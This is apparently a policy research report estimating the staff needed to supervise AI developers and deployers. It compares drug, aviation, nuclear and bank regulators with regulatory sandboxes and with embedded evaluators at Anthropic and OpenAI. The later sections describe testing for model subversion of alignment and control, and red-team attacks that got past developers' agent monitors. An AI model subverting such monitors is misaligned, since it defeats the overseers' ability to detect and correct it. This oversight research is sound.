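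The aviation comparison in the same work suggests a larger staff. The FAA's certification service employs over 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, although very few companies build airliners. The service also covers engines, parts and small aircraft, so 1,400 is too high for a direct comparison, but it shows that a regulator with few large applicants can still have a large staff.

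*Certified Safe* suggests that a regulator could save on scarce experts by leaving much of the testing to the more trusted developers. Delegation saves the regulator's hours but leaves its staff knowing less about the product. The FAA let Boeing's own employees handle much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and it did not fully understand one of the plane's flight control systems. That system pushed down the noses of two of the planes, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

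The FDA's hours per application are a reasonable starting point for estimating one AI task, the review of a major new model before release. The figure could be too low even for that task, because FDA reviewers judge evidence from trials whose basic design has been settled for decades. *Certified Safe* calls the lack of a reliable list of requirements for AI perhaps the most threatening problem for its proposal. Until such a list exists, reviewers of AI models would have to work out what counts as good evidence while judging it.

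A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, but companies submit thousands of requests to change how they make their drugs, what they say about them and which diseases they sell them for. The common objection that drugs stay the same after approval while AI models keep changing is therefore only half true. The FDA requires advance approval for only some changes. About half of the 3,454 manufacturing changes in fiscal 2025 needed it, and companies could make the rest during the review. For devices that contain AI, a manufacturer can also get approval for a plan that describes future updates and how it will test them, and then make those updates without a new application.

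An AI regulator could copy both methods, but the hard part would be telling small changes from large ones. A chemist can usually predict which changes to a factory might affect a drug, but further training can give a model abilities that its developer didn't expect. Somebody may therefore have to test the model to decide whether it needs a review. If updates arrived in bursts, a fixed review window would also require the regulator to hire enough reviewers for its busiest months.

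Use before release is a bigger gap in the comparison. A drug company can't quietly give an unapproved drug to its own staff, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model for its own coding and research for months. *Certified Safe* lists unapproved internal use among the main challenges and proposes starting oversight before training for that reason. The FDA's closest equivalent is the permission a company needs before testing a drug on people, along with the safety reports it must send during the trials. An AI regulator would probably need this part of the FDA's work most, but the 7,849 hours per application don't include it.

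## Staff per participant in regulatory sandboxes

Regulatory sandboxes give a few firms a shorter, voluntary version of the early advice that the FDA gives drug companies before they apply. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox in 2016, for financial technology. Data protection authorities in the UK and Norway followed with sandboxes for products that use personal data, many of them AI systems. Every EU country must now set one up for AI.

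### One project in Norway

Norway's data protection authority took the first AI projects into its regulatory sandbox in 2021. In a later project, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) asked how a public body could lawfully use Microsoft's M365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read every document and email its user can open. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) describes the case.

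The work begins with selection, in which staff from several disciplines interview every applicant, an outside group judges the benefit to society, and the authority's managers choose. In what one official called "helping many by helping one," the managers favor questions that many other organizations also face.

The authority and the participant then agree on a plan, and their first meeting narrows the project to a few legal questions. NTNU mapped 15 typical administrative processes and picked three to try: gathering information for white papers, writing meeting notes and handling cases by email.

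Most of the advice comes in three to five workshops with the authority's lawyers, technologists and social scientists. At NTNU, 15 people tried Copilot. The project found that if a student emailed to request special exam arrangements for health reasons, Copilot would receive the health data. Copilot could also assess the feelings of people in a meeting.

The Norwegian authority does little monitoring, because it provides no test platform and cannot waive the law. Financial sandboxes need more monitoring, since firms often test products on real customers. In a survey described by CGAP, a financial inclusion group housed at the World Bank, almost 70 percent of 23 regulators with sandboxes had set consumer safeguards. These can include a cap on the number of customers or transactions, and someone has to check that the firm stays within it.

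The project ends with a public exit report, which the authority starts writing while the workshops are still running. The report on NTNU recommended that the university map the data it holds and limit the tasks it gives Copilot. NTNU decided against full deployment.

### Which steps take the time

Datatilsynet, the Norwegian authority, said in its 2021 annual report that it had about five FTE for the sandbox, out of just over 60 in the whole agency. The sandbox's budget was almost the same in 2022, so it probably used about ten FTE-years over the two years. It completed ten projects in that time, or one per FTE-year, which is about 1,480 productive hours.

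The authority has not broken those hours down by step, but some can be estimated. A project manager spends about half their time on a project, which usually lasts three to six months, and normally works with two colleagues. If the colleagues also work half time on it, the team uses 0.4 to 0.75 FTE per project. Planning, workshops and much of the report writing would then take about 40 to 75 percent of the sandbox's total labor.

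Selecting participants takes much less staff time. The authority received 57 applications in its first three rounds. Even at 20 hours each, reviewing them would have taken 1,140 hours, or 8 percent of the total.

The rest went to setting up the program, finishing reports and telling other organizations what the projects had found. By March 2023 the sandbox had sent out 22 newsletters, and by April it had released 14 podcast episodes. *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023), an evaluation the authority commissioned, found that internal approval of the exit reports took too long, though more of that time may have gone to waiting than to work.

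### Comparing programs

The relevant staffing ratio is staff per participant active at one time. Norway's ten projects took 30 to 60 project-months over two years, so on average 1.25 to 2.5 projects ran at once. With five staff, the sandbox had two to four per active participant.

| Program | Applied | Admitted | Length of trial | Staff | Staff per active participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's data protection authority, 2021–22 | 57 | 11 | 3–6 months | about 5 FTE | 2–4 |
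| UK Information Commissioner's Office, 2019 | 64 | 10 | – | dedicated team plus other staff | – |
| Spain's AI Act pilot, 2025 | – | 12 | – | – | – |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority, first two rounds | 146 | 50 | up to 6 months | – | – |
| Financial sandboxes in a 2019 survey | 522 | 200 | – | usually 3–5 | roughly 1–2 |

Only the Norwegian ratio uses a staff total for a single program. The sandbox team at the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, scored all 64 applications against its criteria (ICO, 2019). The ICO chose ten (Hulme, 2020, *Combining privacy and innovation*). It now asks firms for a short expression of interest and holds a call with them before inviting a full application, which should save staff time on unsuitable candidates.

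The last row comes from CGAP and the World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019). Of the 62 financial regulators surveyed, 31 responded, 27 of them completely. At most 20 regulators gave figures for applications, so the 200 accepted firms come to at least ten per sandbox. If each sandbox had run for two years and each firm had stayed for six months, about 2.5 firms would have been active at a time, and a team of three to five would have had one or two people per firm. Both durations are guesses, so this ratio is much weaker evidence than Norway's.

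CGAP judges a team of three to five people adequate in most cases, but regulators in the survey reported between 1 and 25 full-time employees and budgets from $25,000 to over $1 million. CGAP suspects that the budgets vary so much partly because only some regulators counted salaries. Some respondents also had no sandbox and were describing advice desks or startup accelerators instead.

Financial sandboxes probably use fewer staff per firm than Norway's sandbox does. The FCA accepted 50 firms in its first two rounds, and 41 of them tested a product, according to its 2017 review. At Norway's rate of one FTE per project, supervising those 41 firms would have taken 41 FTE, more than any team in the survey had.

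Sandbox staff often have other duties at the regulator, which makes all these counts less certain. Of the 25 regulators that answered a question about recruitment, 19 used existing staff. The Information Commissioner's team calls on experts elsewhere in the office. In Norway, project managers come from the authority's ordinary departments. Stenstadvold and colleagues found that the sandbox's own funding roughly made up for the borrowed time, but that staff used to inspecting found it hard to switch to advising. They recommended permanent, experienced project managers and more technical expertise.

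Norway's sandbox cost 18.2 million kroner over 2021 and 2022, or about $200,000 per completed project at the exchange rates of the time. Its funding has since fallen. According to Norway's digital ministry, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, the sandbox received 7 million kroner in 2023, and its agency had 68 employees, or 57 full-time equivalents.

### The EU's new deadline

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. The original deadline was August 2, 2026. Nine days before it, the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the deadline to August 2, 2027. A timeline from the European Parliament's research service, *AI Act* (EPRS, 2025, updated October 2026), gives the same date.

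Most countries would have missed the old deadline for setting up an AI sandbox. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites a count from August 2025, when only Spain had a working one. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and its AI agency used the experience to write compliance guidelines, published in December 2025.

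The detailed rules were also late. They have to cover how firms apply, what goes into the sandbox plan and the exit report, and how the authorities involved work together. The European Commission published a draft in December 2025, and it was still a draft when the EU's data protection supervisor commented on it in March 2026 (EDPS, 2026). Under the draft, small firms take part free of charge, while authorities may recover their costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. In September 2026 the Commission also proposed common principles for sandboxes in every field. These would not be binding (Divissenko, 2026, *National Regulatory Sandboxes*).

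The act requires countries to give their sandboxes enough resources but doesn't specify how many staff. If all 27 ran one on Norway's scale, they would need 135 FTE and could complete about 135 projects a year. Joint sandboxes would reduce the total staff needed. However, trials in the EU version may include supervised testing in real-world conditions, which would require more staff for monitoring that Norway's program mostly lacks. Staffing would also rise because data protection authorities and other regulators must take part when a system falls within their remit, so a single project may need a team from each. Norway has tried this on a small scale. Its financial regulator joined the data protection authority on five projects about data sharing, as Finanstilsynet's *Fem prosjekter tas inn i den regulatoriske sandkassen for å utforske datadeling* describes.

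Marcelin warns that uneven funding could leave some countries with much weaker sandboxes than others, and that companies might choose the least demanding one. They would have an incentive to do so because authorities cannot fine a participant that follows its sandbox plan in good faith.

The amended act also lets the Commission's AI Office open a sandbox for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. This would mostly cover frontier developers' own products, but small and medium-sized firms get priority, so the AI Office may learn little from the sandbox about the largest developers.

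### Coaching more than policing

These ratios are a poor guide to how many staff it takes to supervise an unwilling firm. Firms volunteer for sandboxes because they want advice, and a firm with something to hide has good reason not to apply, especially in Norway, where applicants must agree to let the authority publish what it learns.

The regulators then choose the applicants they can help most. Norway admitted 13 of 63 applicants in its first four rounds. In the financial survey, regulators made about a quarter of their rejections because the applicant did not need the sandbox and another quarter because the product was not truly innovative. Norway's authority also prefers partners who can commit their own staff, which favors large public bodies. Of its first 16 projects, 13 had some connection to the public sector.

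Sandbox staff also do different work from inspectors. Norwegian officials told Paul and Åm that a sandbox "is not a compliance check." Participants may ignore the advice, and the authority states in its framework that it does not intend to take corrective action against them during the project. In one case, the authority concluded that Norway's welfare agency lacked a sufficient legal basis for using people's data to predict who would need follow-up during sick leave. An inspector might have ordered the agency to stop, but the official on the sandbox project described pressing the ministry to change the law. Officials were surprised that nothing seemed to have happened since, but they had no routine way to follow up after a project ended.

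Financial sandboxes come closer to policing. About half of the regulators that run them waive some licensing rules during the trial, but most require full authorization at the end, and regulators have sometimes made firms leave early. Even so, regulators named guidance as the main thing they offer.

Coaching a firm could take more or less labor than policing it. In 2023 the Norwegian authority opened over 4,200 new cases and carried out 119 inspections. Outside the sandbox, it had roughly 53 FTE, or one for every 80 cases. A single sandbox project therefore used as much labor as 80 ordinary cases, though many of those were probably simple complaints. The New York Fed, however, used about 21 FTE for each of its largest firms in 2014, at least five times Norway's sandbox ratio, partly because its examiners follow a whole company all year and keep checking its corrections. The Norwegian sandbox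 figure is a fair guide to the labor needed to work through a few new legal questions with a cooperative organization. An AI supervisor would have some work like that, particularly with firms it had never dealt with before.

### Whether the learning pays for itself

Supporters of sandboxes argue that the work has later benefits, because staff who have spent months inside AI projects should know what to ask at the next inspection, and hundreds of other organizations with the same question can use one exit report. Some evidence supports this. Of 24 financial regulators, 11 said that their sandbox or similar program had led to changes in the rules. Stenstadvold and colleagues also found substantial professional gains inside the Norwegian authority, and participants had less doubt than anyone else that the work was worthwhile.

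None of this shows that sandboxes save staff time later. The Norwegian evaluation did not look at cost-effectiveness, and only two of its 25 interviews were with the authority's staff and managers. It also found the benefit to organizations outside the sandbox harder to measure, and called for exit reports technical enough for AI developers to use. Officials told Paul and Åm that they hoped sandbox knowledge would improve enforcement, but gave no examples of this.

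Meanwhile, running a sandbox immediately takes time away from enforcement. One official said that running the sandbox meant leaving many cases that called for enforcement action. Paul and Åm also suggest that regularly working as partners could reduce the authority's critical distance from the firms it regulates, a mild form of capture.

In 2021 the sandbox used about five of the Norwegian authority's 60 FTE. To free up that much time within a year, what staff learned from the sandbox would have had to make the other 55 about 9 percent more productive. If the learning stayed useful for five years, a gain of just under 2 percent would be enough. That seems possible for staff who handle AI cases but a lot to expect across the whole agency, where much of the work has nothing to do with AI. This rough calculation leaves out the benefits to firms and the public, which may be the better reason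 to run a sandbox. An agency could test whether sandbox work makes its staff more productive by recording whether those who have done it close AI cases faster, or find more in them, than colleagues who have not.

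## The staff who oversee AI firms now

Public bodies and small teams of private evaluators now oversee frontier developers. Most of the public bodies cannot force a developer to do anything. Developers have let the private evaluators into their offices since October 2026.

### Public bodies

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. The European Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. Since August 2026, the AI Act has also let the Commission fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

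In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists, policy staff and administrative assistants. Many of them do not supervise AI firms. Of the five units the office began with in 2024, one covered AI safety and another covered compliance. The other three worked on subjects such as robotics research and innovation policy. The office also contracts for outside expertise, such as advice from METR, a private evaluator, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

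The UK's AI Security Institute may have more technical experts than the AI Office, but it has no legal power over developers, which give it access by agreement. In 2025 it said it had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, also began by testing models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Congress had provided up to $10 million for the predecessor that year. At the OCC's cost of $374,000 per position, $10 million would pay for about 27 people, or fewer if some of it went on computing.

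The table divides these figures by ten, an assumed number of frontier developers.

| Body | Staff | Power over developers | Staff per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | over 125 of all kinds (2025) | Can demand information, order changes and fine | over 12 |
| UK AI Security Institute | over 100 technical (2025) | Tests by agreement | over 10 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | about 27, inferred from its 2024 budget | Tests by agreement | about 3 |

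These ratios are far higher than the number of people who watch any one developer, because all three bodies also do research, write guidance or work on policy. The ratios are also one or two years old, and staff numbers in this field can change quickly.

Two US states have passed laws on frontier developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general can sue those that break the rules. It did not create a team of supervisors. New York's law, in the version agreed in December 2025, comes closer by setting up an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Developers' duties start on January 1, 2027, so the office has no track record yet.

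Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise most deployers. Countries were supposed to name these authorities by August 2025, but many were late. The act requires each authority to have enough permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI, but it doesn't set a number. An authority with 20 inspectors and 10,000 deployers could spend about three hours a year on each deployer.

### METR's six people at Anthropic

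In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started.

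Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR's team at Anthropic has six people. Anthropic gives them desks, company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

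Anthropic's evaluators also include SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In October Anthropic was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows how much the new terms change. In September, METR (2026) assessed how well a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days to run its own tests, and Anthropic could edit the summary. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on that internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions.

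METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later and drew on much more internal data. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's contribution to the research caused most of the speedup. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

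So readers can check less of what the evaluators conclude, even though the evaluators now see more. Liam Byrne, who chairs a UK parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic in November for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day that wanting to keep the material from competitors was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy by December 11.

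The public also cannot see a bank's confidential information, but government examiners can, and so can the officials who review the examiners' work. No public body has an equivalent right to check METR's interpretation of the evidence at Anthropic.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September, but the program that followed is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each gets access to what OpenAI thinks that organization's assessment needs, such as source code, training data or checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

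Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for signs of subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will test:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
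- Strong tests do not draw out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say so.

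METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. METR chooses its own priorities within that run and looks for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle to a second assessment of the monitors.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks from early December judging whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch behavior such as deception. OpenAI screens each person for security problems and conflicts of interest before approving them. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but not for the staff's work. Transluce can see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model.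 A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refuses.

The ban on publishing about internal models is a serious limit, since one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a developer is to learn about models that outsiders can't test. The committee will at least see the results for those models, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

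Goodfire's arrangement is closer to consulting. Its researchers study what happens inside a model as it processes information, and they will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

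Critics quickly compared the program with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on a preapproved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a real conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

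Two of the assessors agree with much of the criticism. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo says the terms don't meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026). Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training."

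Bank examiners learn a lot by asking several people the same question and comparing their answers. Evaluators can hardly use that method if they need the company's approval to talk to someone and its confirmation before publishing what that person said, and adding more evaluators would not solve this.

### How much labor this is

Some of these arrangements last for weeks and others have no set end, so headcounts make them look more alike than they are. The table converts the headcounts into full-time equivalents (FTE) over a year, assuming everyone works on the assessment full time. It includes two short exercises listed in METR's *Updates*, in which outsiders tried to get past a developer's system for monitoring its AI agents.

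| Work | People | Time | FTE over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | 6 | ongoing | 6 |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | 2 |
| Attacks on OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | 2 | 3 weeks | 0.12 |
| Attacks on Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | 0.06 |

For comparison, the New York Fed used about 21 FTE for each of its largest firms in 2014, not counting support staff or other agencies' examiners. Even the six at Anthropic are less than a third of that. They also have a narrower job, since nobody expects them to follow the company's whole business or make it fix the problems they find.

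METR's size limits how far it can repeat the arrangement. It lists 25 technical staff and seven in operations, besides its leaders and policy staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot it ran early in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Putting six technical staff permanently inside each of those four developers would take 24 of METR's 25.

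Money is less of an obstacle for now. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. At the OCC's cost per position, that would pay for about 190 person-years, although METR's costs are probably quite different and some of the money is for research.

### Too small, too close and without authority

Gyges (2026) answers *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with an unqualified no. The essay appeared in September, a few days after Amodei's promise and a month before the detailed terms.

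One complaint is that the overseers have too few staff. METR had told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands and has millions of users. Gyges doubted that METR had even a handful of people working directly on evaluations. It turned out to have six, which is still too few to keep track of everything a company of Anthropic's size does.

Gyges considers METR's ties to Anthropic more serious. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with friendships like these would often have to give up the audit.

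The financial ties are less direct. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, funded the organization METR grew out of. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR has also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

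AI developers also give METR free tokens, the units in which they sell access to their models. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but Gyges points out that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's are worth millions of dollars.

METR says in its defense that it accepts no money from AI companies, refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, and discloses the conflicts it can't remove. Some of its donors, including the UK's AI Security Institute, have no obvious stake in Anthropic. Free tokens are hard to avoid in an evaluation, because testing a model requires running it. But METR also uses free tokens for its other research and engineering, and it could pay for those tokens itself or ask a government to.

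Taking money from a firm doesn't by itself disqualify an overseer from supervising it. Banks pay about 94 percent of the budget of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines them. The law requires them to pay, so a bank can't punish a harsh examiner by withholding money. An AI developer, however, can withdraw the free tokens it provides at any time.

Gyges treats the lack of authority as the least important objection, but it seems to me the hardest to answer, because more staff and stricter conflict rules would not fix it.

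Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. METR's staff know that, and Gyges expects this knowledge to make them careful about whom they upset.

METR has shown some independence from its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is only one case so far, and outsiders can't tell what a less friendly evaluator would have written from the same evidence.

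### What a few people can test

Gyges measures METR against the job of watching a whole company. Apollo's plan suggests the smaller job of looking for evidence that specific safety claims are false. A handful of experts can do that if they have the right access.

The attacks on the monitoring systems are the best evidence for this. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities. A pair from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI. The work took about 0.06 of a full-time staff year at Anthropic and 0.12 at OpenAI. A small team can quickly disprove a claim that a monitor will catch any serious attack, because it only has to get one past the monitor.

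Supporting a claim takes far more work than disproving one. Suppose a model attempts subversion in one of every 10,000 transcripts. An evaluator who reads 1,000 at random has a 90 percent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no attempt. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the evaluator would need to read about 30,000. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, or 1.7 FTE, and many agents' transcripts take far longer to read.

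The scope of the access matters as much as the hours. If Apollo sees one part of one model's training and finds nothing, that is little evidence about the rest. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits on access could keep Apollo from reaching any definite result. The right to publish those limits is valuable because readers who don't know about them could conclude from a narrow search that the whole model is free of problems.

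Evaluators also need the right skills and consistent methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She added that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testing the whole agent, including both the model and its software, is still expensive, according to EconoTimes.

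A few well-placed experts can thus do well at finding problems a developer missed or didn't report, which is one part of a supervisor's job. But they can't watch everything or make the developer act on what they find.

### Supervision by contract

*Who Can Say No?* is mostly about that last gap. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and stop the action while stopping it still helps. The people with that ability must also be accountable for failing to use it. By that definition, METR's team at Anthropic doesn't have control, because it can detect problems and challenge decisions but can't stop the action.

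The paper proposes three steps. First, a developer publishes who inside the company can stop a system and who answers for approving it, which it can do alone. Next, a contract gives an outsider the power to stop a system and requires a named person to sign off on the decision. Finally, a law makes the arrangement binding on everyone. The paper asks only for publication now, and describes the contract and the law to make clear that publication is not the whole solution.

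Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements fall between the first two steps. They are with outsiders, but they cover access and publication, not the power to stop anything. To grant that power, a contract would have to specify what evidence justifies a stop, who decides, and how long the stop lasts. It would also have to prevent the developer from ending the contract, and with it the evaluator's power, during a dispute.

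That power would also require more staff. An evaluator who only publishes findings can choose what to study and take longer when the work is hard. An evaluator who must approve every major release has to examine each one on time, like a drug reviewer at the FDA, and be ready to defend a decision that could cost the developer a great deal of money.

Rosenbacke and colleagues are hopeful that voluntary steps can lead to binding ones. They studied fifty older control mechanisms, from football referees to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. They note that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks, and that statute later made it binding. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a list of mechanisms that lasted will tend to leave out voluntary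 schemes that faded away or delayed a law.

Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Governments could use it as a starting point, though the company has an interest in how much power its supervisors get.

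## The expertise supervisors need and why it is hard to keep

The six people METR has placed at Anthropic could in principle include one specialist in each of the main skills a supervisory team needs. But then nobody could cover for a colleague who left, and people with these skills have a good reason to leave because the firms they watch pay much more.

### Six kinds of expertise

Specialists in model evaluation design tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the testers prompted it badly or gave it too little time. A supervisory team without such a specialist would have to trust the developer's interpretation of the results.

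Training and infrastructure engineers know how a developer builds its models and where it keeps the records. A team without such an engineer could read every document it received and not notice that a training run was missing from them, or that the company's monitor didn't cover one of its computing clusters.

Security experts check which people and AI agents can access the company's systems. Without a security expert, a team could see signs of a break-in and fail to recognize them, as OpenAI's engineers did at first.

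Deployers also need supervisors who know the field where the AI is used. Software that reads scans may be right 95 percent of the time and still miss most small tumors, a problem a radiologist would think to check for. A credit specialist would know that an applicant's postal code can stand in for race. A frontier developer might need a biologist who can tell whether a model's answers would really help someone make a pathogen.

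Auditors check whether a firm does what its policies require. If a policy requires a senior employee to approve every release, an auditor picks ten releases and looks for the ten approvals. A team of researchers might read the policy and find it sensible without checking whether the firm follows it. Lawyers know what the team may demand and what evidence would survive an appeal. Without a lawyer, a team could fail to ask for documents it has a right to see, or reach a correct finding that it can't enforce.

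Nuclear inspection offers one way to combine such specialties. The NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) has 17 technical tracks, including fire protection and cybersecurity, and inspectors who change tracks have two years to meet the new requirements. Technical experts who are not qualified inspectors can also help if they work under someone who is. An AI supervisor could train a small core of inspectors and borrow other specialists, such as a biologist, for a few weeks.

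Borrowing specialists works only if the agency keeps them, and small groups can shrink fast. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2024) reports that 31 percent of the agency's examiners with advanced information technology skills could retire in 2023, and 62 percent could by 2024. Those percentages would fit a group of 13 people, in which case the share doubled because four more people became eligible to retire.

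### Making an inspector or an examiner

The NRC gives new inspectors 24 months to qualify. They first learn about the agency, the inspector's role and the technology, and can then do limited tasks under close supervision. Next, they study inspection more generally and finish with their own technical track, through a mix of private study, classes and practice at plants. Most written exams have a pass mark of 70 percent.

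At the end, a board of at least three people questions the trainee for about two hours. The NRC tells boards not to spend long testing whether the trainee can recall technical facts. Board members mostly describe situations an inspector might face and ask what the trainee would do.

The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) sets out a separate program through which resident inspectors can qualify. Early on, trainees must show they can take down a safety allegation and judge its urgency. Later they have to find their way around a plant safely on their own. A manager watches them do routine work at a plant before they get a permanent post. They then do the daily work independently while the senior resident teaches them the harder parts. For the final assessment, they receive practice cases 30 to 45 days in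 advance, work out how to resolve them and defend their answers to a board.

The program depends on experienced inspectors to act as mentors, and managers are supposed to release them from some of their normal inspections to make time for it.

Some NRC qualifications take more than two years to complete, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025). Agencies short of qualified people may be tempted to assign work to unqualified staff. The same office had earlier found that resident inspectors in one region were inspecting spent fuel storage without the proper qualification.

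Bank examiners take longer to train. According to the FDIC's recruitment page, *Financial Institution Specialist*, applicants can become commissioned examiners within three and a half years. Until then they work under a more experienced examiner, analyzing a bank's finances, meeting its officials and helping to write the report. They must also pass a technical exam. Those who succeed may get a $10,000 bonus. At the OCC, commissioned examiners can go on to run a whole examination.

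The FDIC spends about $400,000 to train each examiner, according to Bank Director's *FDIC Staffing Shortages Could Impact Banks* (2023).

No comparable program exists for AI supervisors. Recruits from an AI company would already have one of the technical skills, and the NRC gives credit for earlier experience. But they would probably still need to learn how to sample records, question reluctant employees, and write findings that hold up when the firm disputes them. Two years seems a reasonable guess for someone new to both the technology and inspection, and less for someone with experience in either.

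### Trainees per qualified supervisor

An agency that wants a steady number of qualified people has to keep some trainees on the payroll at all times. If it has Q qualified staff who stay for an average of S years after qualifying, Q/S of them leave each year, and the same number must finish training. Each trainee takes T years, so the agency needs Q × T/S trainees at once:

**trainees per qualified person = T / S**

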